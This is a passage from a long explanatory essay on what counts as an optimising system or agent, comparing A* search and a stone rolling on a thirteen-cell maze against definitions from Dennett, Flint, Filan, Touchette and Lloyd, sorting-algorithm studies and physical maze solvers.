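Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the dependence, which shows up in the starting probabilities, and call their definition relative. Suppose an observer favours short programs and doesn't care how long they take to run. Then any agent can also be described as a device, and the description is longer by a fixed amount, the length of a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. If the observer also penalises long running times, the penalty counts the planning done by devices but not by agents, and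 almost everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. Observing the system itself doesn't determine how large these penalties should be.

*Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) treats optimisation as a type of what Abram Demski calls *Vingean agency*, which is agency that appears only to a limited observer. The term refers to Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He can't predict what she will do, but he can expect her to serve her own goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. Likewise, someone who has found a 60-move route across a big maze can predict that A*'s route will be no longer than that, without knowing any of its turns. In the thirteen-cell maze there is almost nothing to predict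 in this way, because anyone can see the shortest routes at a glance. If Bob becomes able to compute everything Alice does, her Vingean agency disappears, even though she hasn't changed.

This also qualifies a claim on LessWrong's page about agency, that a more agentic being's actions are easier to predict from its goals. As an agent improves, a weaker observer can predict its results more easily but may find its individual actions harder to predict.

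The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a version of this objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict Wall Street by tracking particles. Dennett replied that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it would succeed are "perfectly objective". The Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while placing an order. If they saw only those movements, they would miss that countless others would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

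The matching fact about A* is that any of the three shortest routes would have brought the walker to the goal on its sixth move. Dennett is right that this is true whoever is watching, and that it stays true after somebody works out the actual route. But a mind with unlimited computing power could trace the other two routes too, so it could do without the summary and still miss nothing.

Dennett's standard for a real pattern is also very easy to meet. "The stone ends at the goal, except from these six cells" takes about 20 bits instead of 48, so it describes a real pattern, although it is a poor way to think about stones. Dennett accepts that patterns can compete. In one of his examples, Jones bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that makes few. Both get rich, and there may be no fact about which of them is right. So whether we call A*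 or the stone an "optimiser" can depend largely on our interests.

It is more useful to fix the observer's resources and compare how much work each prediction takes. To predict where A*'s walk ends, an observer needs to know where the goal is and that some route leads there. Predicting the steps takes something like the search itself, which is six expansions here but could be millions on a large map. For the ball on the rugged mountain, there is usually no such shortcut for predicting where it stops. The work required depends on the process and the terrain, and only slightly on the choice of computer. A mind with unlimited computing power could ignore these differences, but they would still exist. Similarly, someone who could track every molecule wouldn't need density to predict that a helium balloon will rise, but the balloon would still have a density.

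On this reply, A* differs from the ball on the mountain in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The reply doesn't settle how large a saving something must offer to count as an optimiser, and there may be no good answer. The 2026 definition also has a difficulty that the 2008 criterion avoided. The 2008 criterion is a rule about when to talk of goals, which can reasonably vary with the speaker. But if optimisation is a viewpoint that somebody takes, as the 2026 definition says, it is hard to say that natural selection was optimising before there was anyone to take it. The obvious repair, which is Dennett's, is to say that a process optimises if the viewpoint would work for a limited observer, whether or not one is present.

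Another approach leaves the observer out. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues (2023), on which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody moves the maze's lower wall from (4,1) to (4,3), which closes the top route and opens the bottom one. Given the new map, A* returns right, right, down, right, right, up. The stone stops in the same pocket as before, and the table of stored moves again fails to adapt. A* "knows" about the change only in the sense that somebody gave it a new map, which may be too weak a sense for Kenton's definition, but the test's result does not depend on how intelligent the observer is.

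## Is a stone rolling downhill an optimising system?

Another test that leaves the observer out is to disturb a process while it runs and see whether it still ends up in the same place. Alex Flint based a definition on this idea in *The ground of optimization*, the 2020 essay that contains the square-root program. On his definition, an *optimising system* tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It keeps doing so despite *perturbations*, or disturbances along the way.

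The definition doesn't require an internal search or an improbable result. It also applies to whole systems, so the candidate is the stone together with the hill, rather than the stone alone. Flint doesn't assume that every optimising system contains one part that optimises another.

### What recovers from a push

If somebody overwrites the square-root program's current guess while the program is running, the next step starts to correct the error, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. With Flint's step size of one thousandth, any guess between 0 and about 15.8 leads back to the square root of two, but a guess of 30 sends the program to about −78, then to about 1,802, and then ever further away. Flint's claim that the program recovers from any number the computer can store is therefore too strong. He accepts that the program is not robust to changes in its other variables.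 If somebody sets the step size to zero, for example, the guess never changes again.

A ball in a valley recovers in the same way. If somebody changes its position or speed, it will still roll to the bottom, so the ball and the valley form an optimising system. If the valley has several low points, Flint counts all of them as targets. The ball does not recover from every change, since it would stop rolling if somebody turned it into a cube.

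Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If somebody puts a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a capable robot lifts it over. The ball and robot together can absorb more kinds of disturbance, so Flint says that they optimise more strongly. He sees no sharp line between systems that optimise and systems that don't, only degrees of robustness, which depend on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be.

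The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, because flipping one bit in its memory might disable it or make it push the ball uphill. Flint points this out, but he gives no rule for weighing the disturbances the robot can handle against those it introduces. Two systems can each be more robust than the other in some respect, so his degrees don't always rank them.

Billiard balls and a satellite are his examples of systems that aren't optimising systems. If somebody moves one ball while several are bouncing around a table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. If somebody nudges a satellite, it enters a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one.

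Both verdicts depend on the choice of target. If the target is any arrangement in which no ball is moving, the billiard table reaches it however often somebody interferes, as long as they eventually stop. A reader of the essay pointed out that a satellite gradually loses speed to drag, so it tends towards the Earth's surface as reliably as a ball tends towards the bottom of a valley. Flint is also inconsistent about the satellite, because he later gives it as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. His first verdict is right for an orbit without drag, because neighbouring orbits don't close in on it the way paths close in on a stable limit cycle.

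### The bottle cap

Flint was partly answering Daniel Filan's 2018 post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. Filan criticises the idea that a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A cap keeps far more water in a bottle than there would be without it, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to do that.

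Filan admitted that the bottle cap example wasn't very compelling, because Yudkowsky's definition already excludes the cap, which is simpler to describe without a preference. His second example, the liver, is harder to describe. Without a working liver he would die and earn nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

Flint gives two reasons why the capped bottle is not an optimising system. Its basin and its target set both consist of the states in which the water is inside the bottle, so the system never moves from a larger set to a smaller one. And if somebody puts a water molecule outside, nothing brings it back.

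The first reason depends on how one defines the basin. A reader objected that the basin could include every position of the water, inside or outside the bottle, which would make the target set smaller than the basin. The second reason still excludes an ordinary cap. The reader then imagined a cap in a sealed room that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. All the water would eventually collect in the bottle, and the system would qualify as an optimising system. Such a cap would need a source of power, since a passive one would break the second law of thermodynamics. Even so, the example shows that whether the system qualifies depends on the water returning to the bottle.

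A commenter on the bottle cap post had suggested something close to Flint's answer. A superintelligent cap that was determined to stay on its bottle and could make whatever it needed would stay on in many more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including some where people tried to remove it.

In the liver example, Flint says the optimising system is the person together with the economy, because a person who wants money can get around many obstacles. He thinks that asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids Filan's absurd conclusion, but it doesn't give Filan the definition he wanted, one that would let people tell whether a program optimises by inspecting it before it runs. Filan wrote in a later review of his own post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

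### Disturbing A* and the stone

Flint doesn't discuss A*, so the results below come from applying his definition to the thirteen-cell maze and are not his own.

If the goal is the only target, the stone's basin contains seven of the thirteen cells. If we follow his treatment of valleys with several low points, the pocket is also a target. The stone then reaches a target from all thirteen cells, and no single push can prevent this. The stone and the maze qualify under either choice, unless seven cells are too few for a broad basin or two of thirteen are too many for a small target set, and the definition sets no threshold for either.

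The stone's position is its whole state, so pushing it to another cell is the same as starting it there. A review of *The ground of optimization* argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant for any system, because a system that stays inside its basin must still reach the target. The clause is still useful as a reminder to ask which parts of the system somebody might change, and A* has many more such parts than the stone.

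A* succeeds from all thirteen cells when started afresh, but changing its records during a run can make it fail. Suppose that before the search expands (3,3), somebody wrongly marks (4,3) as already dealt with by recording a distance of 0 for it without adding it to the frontier. When A* expands (3,3), it finds a route of length 4 to (4,3). Because this is longer than the recorded distance, A* doesn't add (4,3) to the frontier. It expands all nine cells in the three left-hand columns, empties the frontier and reports that no path exists, although the way round the top is open.

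Marking (3,3), (4,3) or (5,3), which lie on every route, has this effect if it is done before the search begins. If somebody marks any one of the other eight cells, not counting the start and the goal, A* still returns a path of six moves.

The walk is also easy to disrupt if the walker just follows the finished list. Suppose it has made two moves and is at (3,2) when somebody puts it back on (2,2). Its remaining moves, up, right, right and down, take it to (4,3), where the wall blocks the last move and it stops two moves short of the goal. The remaining moves lead to the goal from only four of the twelve cells somebody could have moved it to at this point, while the stone reaches the goal from seven of them.

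Running A* again before every move solves both problems. The walker plans from wherever it is, and if one search wrongly finds no path, the walker loses a turn and searches again with clean records. The table shows how often each system still reaches the goal.

| Disturbance | Stone | A* run once | A* run before every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in any of the 13 cells | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
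| Move from (3,2) to any of the other 12 cells | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Wrongly mark one of 11 cells during one search | No records to corrupt | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The stone computes nothing, yet it recovers from a push more often than a walker that follows a perfect plan and never revises it. The table of stored moves recovers from every push without searching. Recovering from a push is therefore poor evidence that a system searches internally. Changing the walls distinguishes these systems better, because A* can handle the change but the stone and the table can't.

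### Sorting with faulty parts

A* is fragile partly because it keeps its records in one place, where a single bad entry can ruin a run. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, tested whether simple algorithms tolerate faults better when many parts share the work. They were interested in how living cells arrange themselves into a body. Tadpoles with scrambled faces, for example, still develop into frogs with their features in the right places.

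The study used three standard methods for sorting a list of numbers. Bubble sort goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes the next number and moves it left until it fits. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and puts it in the next place. In the usual versions, one program controls the whole list. In the "cell-view" versions, each number is a cell that follows its own rule, such as swapping with a smaller neighbour on its right, while the other cells do the same.

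They then froze one, two or three cells. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but others can swap with it, while an immovable one stays where it is. The researchers counted errors as the number of cells smaller than the cell to their left. Both versions tolerated some faults, and the cell-view versions ended with fewer errors than the usual ones. These are the average errors for two of the cell-view versions, over 100 runs each:

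| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The swapping rules explain the results with immovable cells. In selection sort, a cell can swap with a distant one, so the others can get into order around the immovable cell, which then causes about one error. In bubble sort, cells swap only with neighbours, so numbers can't move past an immovable cell. The numbers on each side get into order separately, which usually leaves two errors where the sides meet. A list with few errors can therefore be far from sorted, with many large numbers on the left and small ones on the right.

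One of the results for movable frozen cells doesn't seem to fit the rules. In cell-view bubble sort, any active cell will swap with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order, so an error can last only between two adjacent frozen cells. Three frozen cells can form at most two such pairs, yet the reported average is 2.64 errors. Perhaps some runs stopped early, or the program differed from its description.

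Zhang and colleagues also report that the algorithms sometimes moved away from the goal and later made more progress as a result, which they call *delayed gratification*. They measured progress by the share of cells larger than the cell to their left. For cell-view bubble sort, the net gain after a setback, relative to the size of the setback, rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. For insertion sort it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. They take this as evidence that bubble sort and insertion sort can work around faults, which the stone in its pocket can't do.

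This interpretation depends heavily on the measure. When bubble sort swaps the 4 and the 1 in the list 2, 4, 1, 3, the list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3, and the researchers' measure falls from 75% to 50%. But the number of pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that aren't neighbours, also falls, from three to two. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers this count by exactly one, so bubble sort and insertion sort never increase it, with or without frozen cells. If we treat this count as height, both algorithms go steadily downhill like the stone.

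The researchers stress that their algorithms are deterministic, since people might expect escape from a local minimum to require chance. The cell-view versions may not be strictly deterministic, because each cell runs as a separate thread and the computer's scheduling of threads can affect which swap happens first. But the usual versions, which run in a fixed order, also showed delayed gratification, so the observation doesn't depend on scheduling.

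In another experiment, cells that followed different algorithms shared one list. They still sorted it, and cells with the same algorithm tended to cluster during sorting, although none of the rules involved clustering. When cells with one algorithm sorted in ascending order and cells with the other in descending order, the lists settled into partly sorted states, with between 38% and 74% of cells in order.

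In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, Hacker News user vladiim relays an objection from Brett Hall, host of the podcast TokCast. Hall argues that once each number acts on its own, the researchers are no longer studying the original algorithms, and that it has been well known since the Game of Life that simple local rules can produce unexpected patterns. This is a fair criticism of the claim to have found hidden abilities in familiar algorithms. It matters less for robustness, because the comparison was meant to show what changes when the parts act separately.

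### The search for a formal definition

Readers of Flint's essay found several gaps in the definition. One noticed that adding irrelevant variables can enlarge a basin. Suppose we attach ten switches to the maze, and they all turn off after the first tick. The stone's basin grows from 7 states to 7,168, while its target is still a single state. Another described someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. This person has no target set of states, because going faster would always be better.

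The reviewer who called the perturbation clause redundant also objected that the definition leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

In 2021, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar took up Flint's ideas in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. In the Game of Life, a perturbation means switching cells on or off. A two-by-two block of live cells restores itself on the next tick after losing one cell, but disappears after losing two. By Flint's definition, the block is a very weak optimising system.

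In 2023, Alex Altair proposed replacing the target set with an ordering of states. Dovetail, the research group he founded, says on its page of terms that a system is an optimising system if its trajectory goes up a given ordering. This definition covers the traveller who always wants to go faster. Robustness becomes one measure of an optimiser's strength, along with how far the system rises in the ordering and how long it keeps rising.

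In the maze, whether a process counts as optimising therefore depends on how the cells are ranked. If cells with a shorter open route to the goal rank as better, A*'s walker improves at every step, from six moves away to none, and the stone improves from six to four before it stops. If cells further downhill rank as better instead, the stone still improves at every step, but the walker gets worse when it climbs out of the pocket.

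Dovetail's *Defining optimization* says that optimisation still has no accepted formal definition. It lists the bottle cap as a difficult case, along with systems that eventually wander through all their possible states, where optimisation can only be temporary. Even a precise definition might not let anyone check whether a real system is optimising, so the group is also looking for practical tests. Most proposed definitions include very simple systems that settle into an attractor, as a ball does in a valley. Dovetail accepts this and treats them as boring optimisers, and considers agents more interesting.

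## What keeps every physical process from counting?

A definition of optimisation that includes a ball in a valley may include every physical process, because we can call whatever a process ends up doing its target, and then it has hit its target perfectly. If we rank the pocket at (3,2) first among the thirteen cells, the stone scores 3.70 bits for stopping there, as many as A* scores for reaching the goal. A walker that never moves scores the same if we rank the start first.

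### Is gravity an optimisation process?

Water might count as an optimiser even though it often fails to reach the lowest place available. Its target may be any hollow, and out of all the places the water in a bucket could go, it reliably ends up in hollows. One reply is that gravity explains the motion of both water and planets, so describing a target adds nothing. That is a reason to prefer the shorter description, but it doesn't identify a property that water lacks.

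A better reply is to test the supposed target on new cases. After a single run, a process seems to have every target that its result fits, so gravity might be a process for collecting water in basements. Watching the process in other settings rules out most of these targets. If a narrow one survives, we can use it to predict what will happen in a setting we haven't seen. In the maze, a stone released at (1,2) suggests the target (3,2), but a stone released at (1,3) rolls to the goal and rules that out. After enough releases and changes to the walls, the only target left is "a cell with no lower neighbour". This predicts where stones stop, so the stone passes the test, even though the target only restates the stone's rule for stopping.

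Some people accept this result and call gravity a weak optimisation process. They take its target to be a short distance between masses, and they call it weak because a table is enough to stop a cup from getting closer to the Earth. Their opponents answer that the weakness comes from the choice of target. General relativity describes free fall as motion along the straightest paths through curved spacetime, and if the target is to move matter along those paths, gravity achieves it perfectly. A score for optimisation power would then mostly reflect how well somebody had chosen the target.

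The defenders add that a powerful optimiser does well on a wide range of targets. An AI that makes paperclips could make shoes just as well if it had that goal, whereas gravity does only one thing. The opponents suspect another trick, because anyone can divide one target into a thousand smaller ones and call the process versatile. But this trick is easy to spot, because the smaller targets are too similar to count as a wide range.

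Natural selection is a harder case for the defenders. Nobody can set it to make paperclips, and in a fixed environment it has only one target. Biologists also infer that target from the results, since they measure fitness by counting surviving offspring. They avoid circular reasoning by using the fitness of earlier generations to predict that of later ones.

### The principle of least action

The principle of least action seems to give physical processes a target that nobody chose after seeing the result. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle was infinitely "intelligent" by Yudkowsky's definition. The commenter couldn't predict the paths of several bodies that pull on one another, but each path turned out to have a smaller action than any the commenter could have suggested, much as Kasparov's moves are surprising but turn out to be good.

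The action of a path is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the time the path takes. If we fix where and when the path begins and ends, an object without friction follows a path whose action is *stationary*, meaning that a slight change to the path makes almost no difference to the action. The bottom of a valley and a mountain pass are both stationary points of a landscape, although the pass is the lowest point on the ridge and the highest point on the road across it.

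A physical path doesn't always have the least possible action, although the comment assumes it does. For example, a ball of mass 1 rests at the bottom of a bowl in which a small, full swing back and forth would take 2π seconds. Staying still for T seconds has an action of 0. An imagined path that goes out to a distance *a* and returns, x = *a* sin(πt/T), has an action of (*a*²/4)(π²/T − T). This is positive when T is less than π and negative when T is greater than π. In the second case, the ball still stays at rest, even though the imagined path has a lower action.

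The principle also needs both ends of the path to be given, so it can't explain why the object ends up at one point instead of another. A* needs its goal in advance too, but somebody can enter that goal before the walk begins, whereas we learn where a ball will be by working forward from its present position and speed. The principle's usual form also leaves out friction, without which the real stone would never come to rest.

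### Changing the target

*Retargetability* is how easily a small change can give a system a different target that it reaches equally well. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint asks whether a microscopic change is enough. Changing a few memory registers gives a robot a new place to put a vase, but a change that small generally can't send a ball to a different resting place. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

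A* does very well on this test. Changing its goal from (5,2) to (5,1) alters one number, and it then returns a seven-move path to the new goal. To set the same goal for the stone, we have to change the height of all thirteen cells of the hill, since each is now one unit nearer to the goal or further from it. Even then, a stone released at the start stops in a new pocket at (3,1). If we build a new hill for each of the thirteen possible goals, the stone reaches the goal in 145 of the 169 combinations of start and goal, while A* reaches it in all of them.

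People who think that flowing water optimises reply that water will run down any surface we build. They also ask where this requirement came from, since standard definitions of optimisation don't mention it. Supporters of the requirement might agree that iron balls rolling on a table are an optimisation process if moving magnets under the table changes where the balls settle. We could make the stone's goal adjustable too by mounting the maze's cells on motorised posts, with one dial for each coordinate of the goal. Changing the goal would then be as easy as editing a number in A*.

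The stone follows the same rule on the posts as on a hillside, so retargetability belongs to the whole apparatus, and whether we find it depends on how much of the apparatus we include. Supporters of the retargetability criterion also seem to apply it unevenly. They count natural selection as retargetable because a new environment favours different traits, but a new hillside is also a new environment for the stone. A chip with A*'s goal permanently built in could not be retargeted, but it would run the same search and find the same path, so it would be strange to say that it was not optimising.

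Retargetability is still useful to know about, because a small part of a retargetable system usually sets the target. An observer who finds that part can learn the target before seeing the result.

### Romeo and the iron filings

William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, contrasted Romeo with iron filings. Romeo moves straight towards Juliet, as filings move straight towards a magnet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or goes round it. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not reach the magnet, while Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path. In another of his examples, air bubbles trapped underwater beneath an upturned jar stay pressed against the glass, but a frog trapped there swims down and escapes under the rim.

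The frog's dive is like A*'s step from the pocket up to (3,3), which is not possible under steepest descent. For a wider test, we can replace the maze's two walls with a single wall in any of the thirteen cells other than the start and the goal. A* reaches the goal in all thirteen cases. The stone fails in the three cases where the wall is on its straight route along row 2 and reaches the goal in the other ten, so it never gets round a wall that is in its way.

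Water does better than the stone. If water keeps arriving at the start of the original maze, it runs into the pocket and collects there. Once the pool is one unit deep, it spills over at (3,3) and runs down to the goal. At each step, water spreads into the lowest dry cell that borders a wet one. Greedy best-first search follows the same rule, with the edge of the water corresponding to the frontier. Water has no more desire to get round the wall than the filings have, but it gets round because, unlike the stone, it can be in many places at once.

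### Feedback and the ball in a bowl

Scientists and philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tied purpose to negative feedback, in which an object corrects its behaviour according to how far it still is from a goal. A target-seeking torpedo therefore counts as purposeful, but a clock doesn't, because it isn't heading for any final state.

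A ball in a bowl seems to qualify as well, since the slope pushes it back towards the bottom whenever it moves away. An A* walker that follows a finished list of moves has no feedback, because nothing corrects it on the way, but one that runs A* again before every move does. Rosenblueth and his co-authors did allow for purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog, which gets no further information about the frog once the strike has begun.

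Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), required some independence between the things that have to match. For Nagel, a disturbance and the response that compensates for it must be able to vary separately. When a person gets cold, shivering replaces some of the lost heat, but no law of physics prevents a cold body from keeping still. When somebody pushes a ball up the side of a bowl, the slope at that point fixes the force that pushes it back, so the response can't vary separately from the disturbance. The walker that replans passes this test because its memory could hold any list of moves at any cell, and running A* makes the list fit.

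However, whether a system meets this condition depends on which variables we choose to describe it. We can describe the ball by its position and speed, which are independent at any moment because a ball at a given point can have any speed. If a push changes the ball's position, later changes in its speed bring it back, so the ball meets the condition after all.

Israel Scheffler (1959), in *Thoughts on Teleology*, criticised the appeal to feedback with the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat has a goal, but there is no mouse to send it signals. Similarly, if somebody adds a wall at (4,3), no route to the goal remains and A* reports that there is no path. Anyone who reads the program can still see that it was searching for a path to (5,2). By contrast, we cannot tell from a stone in the pocket whether it reached its target or fell short.

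Pointing to A*'s written target seems the best answer to the triviality objection, because that target is fixed independently of where A* ends up. But natural selection has no written target, so requiring one would exclude the standard example of an optimisation process.

### Does an optimiser have to use information?

Another proposal is that an optimiser has to use information about the thing it changes. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a theorem about how much a controller can achieve without such information. They treat control as making the final state of a system less uncertain, and they measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is log₂(n) bits when n states are equally likely. An *open-loop*, or blind, controller acts without looking at the system. Earplugs are blind in this sense, whereas noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming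 sound and produce its inverse, which makes them a *closed-loop* controller. The theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the fall in entropy that the controller achieves. ΔH_open is the largest fall that a blind controller with the same actions could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X;C) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the controller's action C carries about the starting state X. Each bit of information can therefore add at most one bit to the fall in entropy that blind control could achieve.

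*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) gives a second proof. Among all the starting states that lead to the same action, a closed-loop controller acts exactly like a blind one. Given its action, it can therefore lower the entropy by at most ΔH_open on average. Knowing the action also reduces uncertainty about the starting state by I(X;C) bits, which gives the second term. An observer who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state, so the limit still holds.

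Their simplest example is a single binary digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can flip or leave alone. If the controller can't read the digit, neither action makes it more predictable. A controller that reads the digit first can always set it to 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy.

The theorem can show from outside that a system uses information. If a system lowers entropy by more than any blind controller could, it must use at least the difference in information. The amount it uses can be much larger. Suppose a controller guesses a random string of five binary digits. A correct guess resets the string to 00000, and a wrong one leaves it alone. A controller that sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last lowers the entropy by 2.17 bits. A blind controller can lower it by at most 1 bit, even from the most favourable starting distribution,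 so the theorem shows only that the first controller uses at least 1.17 bits, when it uses 4.

In the thirteen-cell maze, the minimum is zero. Suppose a blocked move leaves the walker in place, and the walker follows this fixed list without checking where it is: up, up, right, right, right, right, down. It could start in any of the thirteen cells. The first move narrows its possible positions to nine cells, and the next five moves narrow them to five, four, three, two and finally one, which is (5,3). The last move takes it down to the goal. The list removes all 3.70 bits of entropy, and no walker can remove more, so the theorem can never show that a walker in this maze uses information. A* does use all 3.70 bits, since it returns a different list for each starting cell, but the walker's final position is no more certain than with the fixed list.

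According to Touchette and Lloyd, an action can lower entropy only if it sends several states to the same state. A blocked move does this. For example, "up" moves a walker from (1,2) to (1,3) but leaves a walker already at (1,3) in place, so both end up in the same cell. The stone's rule also merges cells, and from a random start it lowers the entropy by 2.70 bits without any sensor.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which state the walker ends in, so a list that always led to a dead end would score as well as one that led to the goal. We could instead compare a walker with the best blind method of reaching the goal, but here the blind list always reaches the goal.

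In this maze, A* gains only speed by using information. Its paths average 3.8 moves, while the blind list takes seven from every cell. A walker doesn't need to look even when it is uncertain about the walls. If the gap might be at the bottom instead of the top, the walker can follow the same list and then go down twice, right four times and up once, which ends at the goal in both mazes.

One list of moves can take the walker to the goal from any open cell in any of a finite collection of mazes, provided that every open cell has a route to the goal and the walker stops when it arrives. Someone could write the list by going through each maze and starting cell, working out where the moves so far would leave the walker, and adding the moves that take it from there to the goal. The list would be extremely long even for a small grid, and its author would need to know all the mazes.

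### Slime mould, droplets and soap films

Some laboratory devices find paths through mazes by physical or biological means. Adamatzky (2016), in *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm*, reviewed designs that use electric current, flowing liquid, slime mould, crawling cells, waves in a chemical medium and growing crystals. He speculated that they all carry out the Lee algorithm, which labels each place in a maze with the number of steps from there to the destination and then traces a path through falling numbers. For the thirteen-cell maze, the labels are:

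| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 6 (start) | 5 | 4 | wall | 0 (goal) |
| Row 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | wall | 1 |

If we treat these labels as heights, the landscape has no pockets, and the stone rolls to the goal from every cell by a shortest route. Making the landscape is the difficult part, and the physical devices do this in different ways.

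According to *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (2017), most of the devices rely on one of two facts. Fluid and electric current meet the least resistance along the shortest path, and a chemical that attracts cells or droplets has its steepest gradient along that path. Current resembles Lee's algorithm less closely. In a maze with two separate routes of lengths 6 and 8, about 57% of the current takes the shorter route and 43% takes the longer, so somebody still has to compare the flows to identify the shorter one. In a dead end, no current flows and the voltage is the same throughout, whereas Lee's labels would still show the way out. Adamatzky notes that some devices need a computer to extract the path from time-lapse images.

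*Thirty eight things to do with live slime mould* (2015) describes two designs for solving a maze with slime mould. In the first, researchers put mould everywhere in the maze and food in two places. The mould forms tubes along all the channels, and flow increases in the tube on the shortest or nearly shortest route between the food sources. The thickest tube shows that route. In the second, the mould follows a chemical attractant that spreads through the channels, so it needs to grow along only one route. In the thirteen-cell maze, the first design would need mould in all thirteen cells and the second in only seven, but the second still needs the attractant to spread through the maze. Slime mould also takes hours or days to trace a path.

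Soap films solve a related problem, joining several points with a short network. After a dip in soapy water, the film between pins connecting two parallel plates shrinks until no small change would make it shorter. For four pins at the corners of a rectangle measuring 1.2 by 1, the shortest network is 1.2 + √3, or 2.93, long. But the film can also settle into one of length 1 + 1.2√3, or 3.08, which is 5% longer. Small disturbances don't free it, so it is stuck much like the stone in its pocket.

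A droplet that follows a chemical gradient resembles the stone, because it responds only to local conditions. But the droplet and the spreading chemical together can adjust to changes in their surroundings. If somebody moves the source, the droplet has a new target. If somebody opens a gap in a wall, the chemical spreads through it and the gradient changes, so the droplet can take the new route. The stone and its hill can't adjust in this way, because the hill keeps its shape until somebody rebuilds it.
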